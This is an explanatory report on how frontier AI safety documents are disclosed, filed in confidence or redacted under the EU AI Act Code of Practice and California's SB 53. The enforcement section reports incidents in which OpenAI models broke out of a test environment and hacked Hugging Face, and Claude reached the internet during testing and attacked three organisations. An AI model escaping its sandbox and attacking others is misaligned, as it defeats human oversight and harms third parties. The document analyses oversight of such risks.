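# Public disclosure, confidential filings and redaction in frontier AI safety documents

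## Which safety documents exist and who may read them

Frontier AI safety documents describe what serious harm one of the most capable AI models could do, how the company that builds it has tested for that harm, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. Companies publish some of these documents online, send others to a government office in confidence, and keep others internal except for a few outsiders who have agreed not to share the details. One model can therefore have several written accounts of its safety, and not everyone may read all of them.

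"Frontier" models are the most capable foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems that can power many different products. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the term this way. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers count computing operations instead. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations. That threshold may soon cover models that are not at the frontier. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's detailed safety rules assumed that the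 rules would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In their statement at the head of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of those rules, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years.

A safety argument is a structured case, made of claims and evidence, that a model's risks are acceptable. For example, a developer might claim that releasing a model will not materially help anyone make a biological weapon. It might support this by claiming that the model knows too little to guide a novice, and that its safeguards would stop it from answering anyway. Each of these two claims would rest on evidence, such as test scores or the results of hiring people to break the safeguards. If the test turns out to be too easy, the claim about the novice weakens, and the whole case then depends on the safeguards. A reader who sees only the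 main claim cannot tell how well it is supported. The closest thing to a definition in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the EU rules is a requirement that developers justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

These arguments cover large-scale harm and leave out most everyday complaints about AI. SB 53 covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. The EU list overlaps with this one but is wider.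 CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers who follow the EU rules must also always assess harmful manipulation. A safety argument that satisfies one regime may therefore not satisfy the other.

### How the rules arrived

Companies wrote such documents before any law required them. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records the promise that leading developers would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. On July 10, 2025, the European Commission released its Code of Practice, which companies can choose to follow to show compliance with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2, 2025, with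 enforcement a year later. California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on March 27, 2026, signed amendments that align it with the California law. The amendments take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois became the third state to enact such a law on July 6, 2026, with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year. SB 315 also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties do not apply until January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

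GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research institute, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that it was making the practice compulsory because, although developers already published frameworks, not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. The legislature had passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists those audits among the provisions dropped from the later bill, and an analysis by the California State Assembly calls SB 53 "very light-touch". As of December 2026, the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in effect, so almost all experience of how these documents work comes from the EU, California and what companies do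 voluntarily.

### What the documents are

A framework is a developer's standing document on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk across all its models. It sets rules in advance, such as which dangerous abilities the developer will test for and what safeguards it will add if a model has them. It need not include conclusions about any particular model. Both the Code and SB 53 require a framework. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The version cited here, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8, 2026.

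Conclusions about a given model's safety appear in other documents. Developers that have signed the Code write a Model Report for the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The full safety argument belongs in this report, which must contain the justification for accepting the risks and the test results behind it.

SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report on their websites when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report contains basic facts such as the model's intended uses and, if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million a year, summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Many developers already published system cards, which are public reports on a model's tests and safeguards, and the law accepts a system card in place of a separate transparency report. A system card can include much more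 than the law requires, but a longer one does not necessarily contain more of the safety argument.

Under SB 53, large developers send the California Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. A company may work with a powerful model for months before releasing it, and during that time it owes the public no transparency report on the model. Anthropic also periodically assesses the risks of its models in a Risk Report, which it writes in full and publishes with redactions. It produces this report under its own policy, which it can change, rather than under a statute.

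### Who reads what

The public includes academics, journalists and customers, but also competitors and people who want to defeat a model's safeguards. The basic reason for redaction is that developers cannot show a document to the first group and keep it from the second. The regulator is a government office with a legal role in receiving the documents: the AI Office in the EU, OES in California and, from 2027, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services (described in the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). An external reviewer is an outside organisation that reads non-public material in confidence and publishes its judgement.

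| Document | Public | Regulator | External reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework under the Code | A summary, and only in limited cases | AI Office: the framework itself | Whatever the developer chooses to show |
| Framework under SB 53 | The document, with marked cuts | OES: the published version | The published version, or more if the developer agrees |
| Model Report (the Code) | A summary, and only in limited cases | AI Office: the whole report, uncut unless national security law requires cuts | No general right to read it; outside evaluators' own reports go in with it |
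| Transparency report or system card (SB 53) | The document, with summaries of risk assessments and marked cuts | OES: the published version | The published version, or more if the developer agrees |
| Summary of internal-use risk (SB 53) | Nothing | OES: a summary, in confidence | Whatever the developer chooses to show |
| Risk Report (Anthropic) | The report, with redactions | The published version, or more if Anthropic agrees | Non-public text, under confidentiality, when a review takes place |

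In the table, only the AI Office has a right to read the complete argument for a particular model. The European public gets a summary in "limited cases". CSET explains that developers must publish one when a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market, and then only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce that risk. CSET regards this as a serious loss of public scrutiny. The loss is smaller than it looks for frameworks, because large developers that also fall under SB 53 must publish a framework in California anyway. California offers no such substitute for Model Reports.

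The California column for regulators shows that OES reads the same text as the public for most documents, even though it has a confidential channel. It receives only a summary through that channel.

Access for external reviewers depends mostly on the developer. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management, also has some say. According to Anthropic's list of changes, since version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, the Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. The company still chooses the reviewers, but the Trust's approval is a real check on it choosing sympathetic ones.

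### Three ways to withhold

A developer can withhold information by cutting text and marking the cut, providing a summary instead of the document, or never writing the information down. These look different to a reader. Suppose a developer tests 50 times whether its model can guide a novice through making a toxin, and in three of the runs the model does far better than the safety argument assumes.

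If the developer marks the cut, the published report has a section on the test, a visible gap, and a note that publishing the missing text would endanger public safety. The reader does not learn about the three runs but knows that something is missing and roughly where. SB 53 requires such a note to describe the character and justification of the redaction, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and requires the developer to keep the uncut text for five years.

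A summary might be a single sentence reporting that the model stayed below the developer's threshold. That may well be true, but someone reading only the summary would not know that three runs had the opposite result, or that somebody decided to leave them out. A person with access to the full record could still compare the two. When a developer cuts text without marking the cut, readers are in much the same position, because they can't tell that anything is missing.

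In the remaining case, the test team discussed the three runs in a meeting and nobody recorded them, or the team never gave the model the tools that would have produced such runs. Even a regulator entitled to read the whole document would learn nothing more. Wider access can reveal what was visibly redacted or left out of a thin summary, but not information that no document contains. A rule on what the document must include would help, as would a reader who can question staff and run their own tests. The Code partly provides such a rule, for example by requiring random samples of a model's test output.

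Many redactions are harmless. A contractor's name, for example, would rarely change anyone's opinion of a model's safety. A redaction is material if the missing text would affect a reader's judgement of the safety argument. Only someone who has read that text can tell whether the redaction is material, so the public has to rely on the word of the developer or a reviewer.

### The question behind the documents

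*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check the companies' claims. This checking can fail even if every document arrives on time, because it requires a reader who has the full argument, understands it well enough to find the weak step, and is free to tell others about it. The central question about the present arrangements is whether the readers who can see the full argument are also able and free to criticise it.

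The public is free to criticise safety documents but sees the least of them. The AI Office sees the most, but the AI Act binds it to confidentiality. In July 2025, the chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter also thought the office was badly understaffed. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and complained that nobody there was assigned to monitor developments at the frontier. External reviewers may have the expertise, but they have to agree the terms of their access with the developer.

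The number of people who could do this reading is also small, and they move between organizations. Since the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined OES and another Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has gone to OpenAI. These moves are not evidence of bias, but they do suggest that regulators, reviewers and developers are hiring from the same small pool.

There is a reasonable case for letting only regulators read safety documents in full. A regulator that reads everything and can act on it may protect people better than a public that reads a redacted version and can only complain. Publishing some details of a safeguard would also help anyone trying to break it. But this case depends on the regulator finding the errors, because outsiders who might have caught the ones it misses have no way of knowing about them.

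## What developers file with the EU AI Office and how it is kept confidential

The AI Office's right to read a full safety argument comes from a code of practice that developers choose to sign. The AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, but it does not mention the Model Report, which contains the safety argument. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues introduced the report in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, which expands the Act's short list of duties into ten commitments, most with several numbered measures. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than they would have if they proved compliance by other means, but following the Code is not conclusive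 evidence that a developer has obeyed the Act.

### Before release

The Act itself requires the first filing: a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The developer can use this notice to argue that the model, despite its size, is not among the most advanced. If the Commission accepts the argument, the systemic-risk duties no longer apply and the developer does not have to write a Model Report.

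Otherwise, the developer next files its framework. Under Commitment 1, the framework must describe the developer's risk tiers (levels of danger that call for stronger safeguards), the safeguards for each tier, and the points in development at which the developer will run extra tests. It must also estimate when the developer will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of its models has reached so far, and explain whether outsiders such as governments have input into decisions to proceed. The developer's management must approve the framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office then gets the unredacted text.

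At least once a year, the developer must also assess whether its framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, listing any breaches and the reasons for them. This assessment would interest a regulator more than the framework does, because it records what the company did. But Measure 1.4, which governs what the AI Office receives, covers only the framework and its updates, so the office would probably have to ask for the assessment.

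| Filing under the Code | When the developer owes it | Cuts the Code allows |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and its updates | Within five business days of internal approval | None |
| Model Report | By the time the model goes on the EU market | Those that national security law requires |
| Model Report update | Within five business days of internal approval | Those that national security law requires |
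| First report on a serious incident | Two to 15 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm | Those that other EU law requires |
| Background records | When the AI Office asks | None named |

Placing a model on the market triggers a Model Report. The Commission reads "placing on the market" broadly, to include using a model in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. A model that only helps the developer's own researchers seems to fall outside this definition, so a developer may be able to use such a model for months without filing a Model Report.

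### Inside the Model Report

Measure 7.2 requires the developer to provide its safety argument, list the conditions under which that argument would fail, and explain how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. For example, a developer might accept a model's biological risk because its filters block nearly all dangerous questions. It would then have to list the discovery of a reliable way around the filters as a condition that defeats the argument. If someone later finds one, the developer has to revise the report, and the AI Office can hold it to the condition it listed.

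Under Measure 7.3, Samwald and colleagues require developers to provide, as evidence, all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. Developers must also explain how they ran and scored each test, how hard they tried to bring out the model's full abilities, and how its scores compare with those of humans. They must compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when testers have drawn out everything it can do. This comparison shows how much of the argument depends on the safeguards.

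Each relevant evaluation must come with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. In the earlier example, the developer's model did far better than expected in three of 50 test runs. Five runs drawn at random would have about a 72% chance of missing all three, and the AI Office would need 31 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The Measure partly makes up for this. The three runs should still appear in the overall results, the developer must include any run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can demand more samples. But the developer decides which runs are informative, and an official who sees nothing odd in the first five may not think to ask for more.

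Model Reports also contain information that has little to do with test scores. Under Measure 7.1, developers provide the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user writes anything) and describe how they have used the model, including to develop or oversee other models. Measure 7.3 requires a full description of the model's security and a high-level description of how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months. Under Measure 7.5, developers report changes that matter beyond this one model, such as a new training method or written reasoning that humans find harder to follow. A competitor would probably value the six-month plan more than any safety result in the report, and a thief would want the security section. The case for confidentiality is strong for these parts but weaker for the reasoning under Measure 7.2.

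Under Measure 7.4, the developer must attach available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, and must either explain why it chose those evaluators or justify having used none. Evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. Developers only have to attach these reports as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, which leaves a gap. A developer can waive an obligation that the evaluator owes to it, but not one that the evaluator owes to somebody else, such as a government that supplied classified test questions.

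### Delivery and updates

Developers must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market. They do not need the office's approval to release the model, and the office has no duty to finish reading the report before the release. The office may receive several hundred pages on the day the public starts using the model.

A developer can also send the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim report without delay. The interim report covers Measures 7.2 and 7.5, so the office gets the argument and the information about wider changes but not the test results or the external reports. A company that releases a model on June 1, 2027 could wait until June 22 to send the evidence. For those three weeks the office would be unable to check the company's claims, much like a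 member of the public reading a summary.

Measure 7.7 requires developers to file "without redactions" unless national security laws that apply to them require redactions. These can include laws from outside Europe. For example, an American company that tests a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons with a US agency might have results that it cannot lawfully send to the AI Office. The Measure does not require the developer to mark or explain such redactions, although California's SB 53 requires both for redactions in published documents.

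Developers must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its argument. Samwald and colleagues give as examples a change in the model's abilities or tools, better test methods, and serious incidents or near misses involving the model "or a similar model", so a developer may have to update its report after an accident at another company. If the developer changes the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update every six months, unless the model has not changed, will be replaced by a stronger one within a month, or qualifies as no riskier than a suitable reference model.

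Developers must also keep documents that the AI Office sees only if it asks. Measure 10.1 requires them to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release. They must also keep track of key risk management decisions, though they need not gather these records in one place until the office asks for them. Having to show how they reached a decision gives companies a reason to write down information that might otherwise go unrecorded.

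Not every model on sale has a complete report yet. Models on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. During the first year, the AI Office did not treat a signatory's partial implementation as a breach of the Code, so some early reports may be incomplete.

### The public summary

Measure 10.2 requires developers to publish summaries of the framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. The developer removes anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

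The duty to publish depends mostly on the word "necessary", which the Code does not define. The argument for a narrow reading is that the AI Office already has the full report, so publication adds little to anyone's ability to manage the risk. On a broader reading, outside researchers help assess systemic risks and need published material to do so. The Code's recitals, which guide its interpretation, give the broader reading some support because they recognise the value of involving academia and civil society in understanding a model's effects. In practice, the developer first decides what is necessary, and the AI Office would have to challenge that decision.

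A developer can still publish more. Confidentiality stops the people who receive its information from disclosing it, and the developer can waive that protection. Under Measure 7.7, a publicly accessible link is one suggested way to deliver a Model Report, so a developer could publish the whole report on its website and send the AI Office the address.

### Who may see a filing

Three articles of the AI Act keep the filings confidential. Article 53(7) covers documents that any developer of a general-purpose model provides, and Article 55(3) covers those that concern systemic risk. Both refer to Article 78, which sets the rules. The recitals of the safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues confirm that Article 78 applies to everything developers send under that chapter.

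Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain. They must protect interests including trade secrets (commercially valuable information that its owner keeps secret), source code, public and national security, and the conduct of investigations. Authorities may request only what they strictly need, must secure it against cyberattack, and must delete it once they no longer need it. EU officials also have a duty of professional secrecy under the EU's founding treaties that continues after they leave their jobs, so an AI Office employee who moves to a developer cannot lawfully take a competitor's Model Report along.

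The AI Office is part of the Commission, and the Act does not keep its files from the rest of the Commission. Relatively few people there are likely to read a Model Report closely. Pisonero Hernández reported, before the office's enforcement powers began, that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, well short of the 100 that the chairs of the safety chapter had wanted for the safety unit.

The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires them to keep what they learn confidential under Article 78 and to have adequate information security. Before appointing them, the Commission must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer during at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible check on bias, but it may rule out some of the most experienced evaluators, because testing frontier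 models before release usually means working with their developers.

A Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts also advises the AI Office. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, who helped draft the safety chapter. The European Commission says all 60 have signed confidentiality declarations. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but the Act gives it no standing right to read Model Reports. It is still the largest group of outside specialists who could in principle see one.

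According to the European Commission, national authorities that need developers' documentation for their own supervision can ask the AI Office to request it on their behalf. Each authority that receives a document has the same duty of confidentiality.

Article 78 has exceptions, most of which allow officials to share information with other officials. Authorities can still exchange information and issue warnings, and companies must still answer to national criminal law. The Commission can also share confidential material with regulators outside the EU, in principle including American ones, if they have signed an adequate confidentiality arrangement. The exception closest to the public interest comes from the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which protects people who reveal a trade secret to expose wrongdoing or to exercise freedom of expression. It may help a whistleblower or a journalist, but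 it doesn't give anyone a right to read the filings.

### Could an outsider obtain a Model Report?

Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's freedom-of-information law, lets any EU citizen or resident ask the Commission for a document it holds without giving a reason. The Commission has 15 working days to reply and can extend this once. If the Commission refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider, and then go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman. There seems to be no public decision on a request for a Model Report as of December 2026, so any prediction of the outcome has to rely on the text of the law and on rulings about other documents.

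The law covers documents that the Commission has drawn up or received and has in its possession. A Model Report that a developer has sent to the AI Office clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the law covers a report that officials can only view on a system the developer controls, since the Commission could argue that it never possessed a copy. Authorities must also delete data they no longer need, so the Commission may no longer have an old report when someone requests it.

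The Commission must then check the exceptions in Article 4. It must refuse access if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine public security, even if there is a public interest in disclosure. EU courts give institutions wide discretion over public security and intervene only when the mistake is obvious. This exception alone would probably be enough to withhold the parts of a Model Report on biological weapons or model theft.

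For the rest, disclosure depends largely on whether the Commission must examine the report passage by passage. In some fields the courts allow a general presumption that disclosing any document in a file would do harm. The leading example is *Commission v EnBW* (2014), in which an energy company requested the Commission's file on a cartel. The Court of Justice noted that competition law strictly limits who may see such a file and for what purpose. Open access under Regulation 1049/2001 would have undermined those limits, so the Commission could refuse the request without assessing each document.

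The Court of Justice treated drug-trial files differently in its January 2020 judgment in *PTC Therapeutics v EMA*. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had decided to give a third party a clinical study report on Translarna, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, after removing some details, such as batch numbers and the method for measuring the drug's concentration. The manufacturer argued that a general presumption of confidentiality should protect the whole report. The court rejected this, holding that an agency may rely on such a presumption where one exists but never has to, and that a company must explain specifically how releasing each piece of information would harm it. A general fear that competitors might misuse the data was not enough.

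Like a clinical study report, a Model Report contains a company's own tests of its own product and goes to a regulator in connection with a launch, and the public bears the risk if the tests are wrong. A company that objected to every line would have the same difficulty as PTC. But the comparison is of limited help to someone requesting a Model Report. In PTC's case, the agency wanted to disclose and the company sued to stop it, whereas the Commission has promised AI developers confidentiality and would be defending its own refusal. The Clinical Trials Regulation also requires publication of study reports once a drug is approved, while the AI Act favours confidentiality.

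The applicant would find it harder to get a report if the Commission opened an investigation, which is when the public would have most reason to want it. The Commission has given AI Act proceedings their own rules on access to the file, which closely resemble those in competition law. Only the company under investigation may see the file. Its outside lawyers and experts must sign terms before they see unredacted documents from others, and they may use the documents only for those proceedings or related ones. The Commission could argue that the reasoning in *EnBW* applies, and the argument seems good.

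An overriding public interest could still justify disclosure, but the applicant has to show it with specific reasons. A general appeal to transparency, or to the dangers of AI, would probably fail. Applicants have won when a legal presumption or the nature of the document supported their case. In 2019 the General Court ordered wider access to studies on whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer, because a separate law presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information about emissions into the environment. In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice found such an interest in disclosing technical standards that form part of EU law. No statute creates a similar presumption for AI risks, and a Model Report is evidence about one product, not a rule that citizens have to follow.

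The closest ruling about AI is also discouraging. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sought documents on iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that tested an automated lie detector for travellers at borders. In 2021 the General Court ruled partly in Breyer's favour, on general legal and ethical material that did not reveal the project's own tools. It let the EU agency withhold most of the rest to protect the companies' commercial interests, and held that the project's published results served the public interest well enough. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in 2023, almost five years after the original request. PTC's case took over four years from the agency's decision, whereas a frontier model may be obsolete within a year.

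A request for a complete Model Report would therefore very likely fail. A narrower request would have a better chance, because Regulation 1049/2001 requires the Commission to release any part of a document that no exception covers. An applicant could ask when a developer filed its report, which outside evaluators it used, what the section headings are, and whether national security law led to any cuts. These facts would be hard to describe as trade secrets, and they would give the public some evidence of whether the confidential channel is working.

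### Developers that have not signed

The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list, nor are Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the one relevant to Model Reports.

Non-signatories have the same duties under the AI Act but choose how to show that they meet them. The European Commission requires them to argue why their alternative is adequate and then assesses the argument. According to the law firm BCLP's summary of the Commission's guidelines, they must also report to the AI Office the measures they have taken. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. Non-signatories must still notify the Commission of models above the threshold, report serious incidents and provide technical documentation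 on request.

Non-signatories have made none of the Code's specific promises. No rule obliges Meta, for example, to attach five random samples to each evaluation, name the conditions that would defeat its safety argument, or send updates every six months. The AI Office can demand much of the same material, but it has to know what to ask for. This also makes non-signatories more work to supervise, and the Commission has told them to expect more requests. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. This matters in practice for Meta, which plans to release its AI agent MUSE in the EU. The Commission confirmed on November 30, 2026 that Meta had told it about the release, according to Κωστάκη (2026), in *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*.

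### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office had to rely on cooperation. It received information and held what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues, which remain its preferred first step. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to compel answers, test models itself, require safeguards, and restrict or recall a model. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

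The AI Office's power to test models matters most for judging a safety argument, because it means the office doesn't have to rely on the developer's own account. Under the European Commission's implementing rules, the office can demand every level of access that the developer's employees have, including access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer can't see what the office is testing. An official who doubts a test result in a Model Report could in principle rerun the test.

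The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give to external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. She did not name the recipients.

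A complete Model Report should already answer some of these questions, because Measure 7.3 requires it to describe the security measures and the access that evaluators received. Outsiders cannot tell whether the office asked because the reports were thin, because the recipients had not signed the Code, or because it wanted more detail.

OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed another incident from the summer, in which Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that the Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies by August 1. Both then handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according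 to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests on October 9, the day the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on models escaping human control.

This is the best available evidence that the AI Office acts on what companies send it. The Office read the two companies' submissions, judged them inadequate and used its new powers within about ten weeks of gaining those powers. The episode is much weaker evidence about the Model Reports, because nobody has said publicly whether the reports for these models had identified the risk of such an escape, or whether either company updated its report afterwards.

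On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission had not opened them by December 6. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Any case will have to deal with the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both incidents because they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Act gives this view some support. Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its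 sale and use, and the research exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions. The drafters probably did not consider whether a test becomes a real-world one when the model escapes from it. It also matters whether the models were already on sale during the tests, since the exemption covers only the time before that.

If the exemption covers the incidents, the AI Office will depend more heavily on the Code, whose signatories have promised to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". For a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report is due within five days and the final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. If the exemption does not apply, the office can demand the same kind of information from any developer, whether or not it has signed the Code.

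An investigation could also lead the European Commission to disclose some of the confidential material. Under the implementing rules, the Commission can require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality, supply a version with clear redactions and describe each redacted passage in non-confidential terms. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It may also disclose confidential information when there is an overriding interest in doing so, after giving the company a week to object. These rules appear in a chapter on the rights of the accused, so their main use will probably be to let a company see the evidence against it. But they also allow the Commission to ask which parts of its decisions contain business secrets, which would make sense before publishing a redacted version.

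## What California makes developers publish and what they may cut

Under the EU's Code, a regulator receives the full text and the public sees very little. California's SB 53 instead requires developers to publish their documents, but they may cut text first, and no official has to see what they cut. How much the public learns therefore depends on what the law requires developers to write and how much of it the redaction clause lets them remove.

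### The published framework

Only large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, have to publish a framework. Section 22757.12(a) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires them to describe how they approach ten subjects:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them
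3. applying safeguards based on the results of those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
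8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. running the company so that staff follow these processes
10. managing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

The word "approaches" requires little detail, so two developers could both comply on the seventh subject with very different descriptions. One might write only that it encrypts its model weights and limits access to staff who need them, which would leave it nothing to redact. Another might spend ten pages on who holds which permissions and how often an outside firm tests the defences.

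The developer must also comply with its framework, and the state can seek a penalty if it doesn't. This gives the developer a reason to be vague, because a promise to test a model every four months is much easier to break than a promise to test it regularly.

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Readers can then compare the two versions and may learn more than they would from either one alone.

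### The transparency report

Section 22757.12(c) requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to include seven basic facts in its transparency report on a new model: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Readers could not tell from these facts whether the model is dangerous.

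Large developers must also include summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments required by their framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps taken to follow the framework. The law does not define "summary" or set a minimum length, and it does not require test methods, scores, or the reasoning behind the decision to release the model. It encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these reports.

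This limits the effect of the redaction clause. A developer that writes a short summary that omits an awkward result has arguably redacted nothing, so it doesn't have to explain the omission or keep an unredacted version.

### The redaction clause, phrase by phrase

The first sentence of Section 22757.12(f) lets a developer redact documents it publishes "to comply with this section", which covers the framework and the transparency report. Martinez (2025) infers that a developer cannot use the clause to cut the summaries it sends to the state in confidence. The clause also does not govern reports that a company publishes voluntarily, so the company can cut those without explaining why.

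The developer "may" redact, so it is always free to publish sensitive text. Any redaction must be "necessary" to serve one of five purposes.

| Permitted purpose | Limit in the wording | Text it might cover |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting trade secrets | The developer's own | An unpublished training method |
| Protecting cybersecurity | The developer's own | The layout of the network that stores the weights |
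| Protecting public safety | None | The step in making a toxin where the model helps most |
| Protecting national security | That of the United States | Results of a test built on classified information |
| Complying with other law | Federal or state law | Personal data about people who took part in a test |

Suppose a British government agency tests a model and asks the developer to keep the results secret. Neither British national security nor British law is on the list of grounds for redaction, so the developer would have to argue that publishing the results endangers public safety.

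Secrets that belong to other companies are a more common difficulty. A contractor might write a developer's biology questions and license them under a non-disclosure agreement. The questions are then the contractor's trade secret, not the developer's, so the first purpose does not cover them. Martinez suggests that the developer could argue that trade secret law itself requires the redaction, but finds it unclear how much redaction that would justify. The developer may breach the contract by cutting too little or break SB 53 by cutting too much. Martinez advises companies to rewrite these agreements to expressly allow the disclosures SB 53 calls for. This is less of a problem for transparency reports, because a summary of the results rarely needs to quote the questions.

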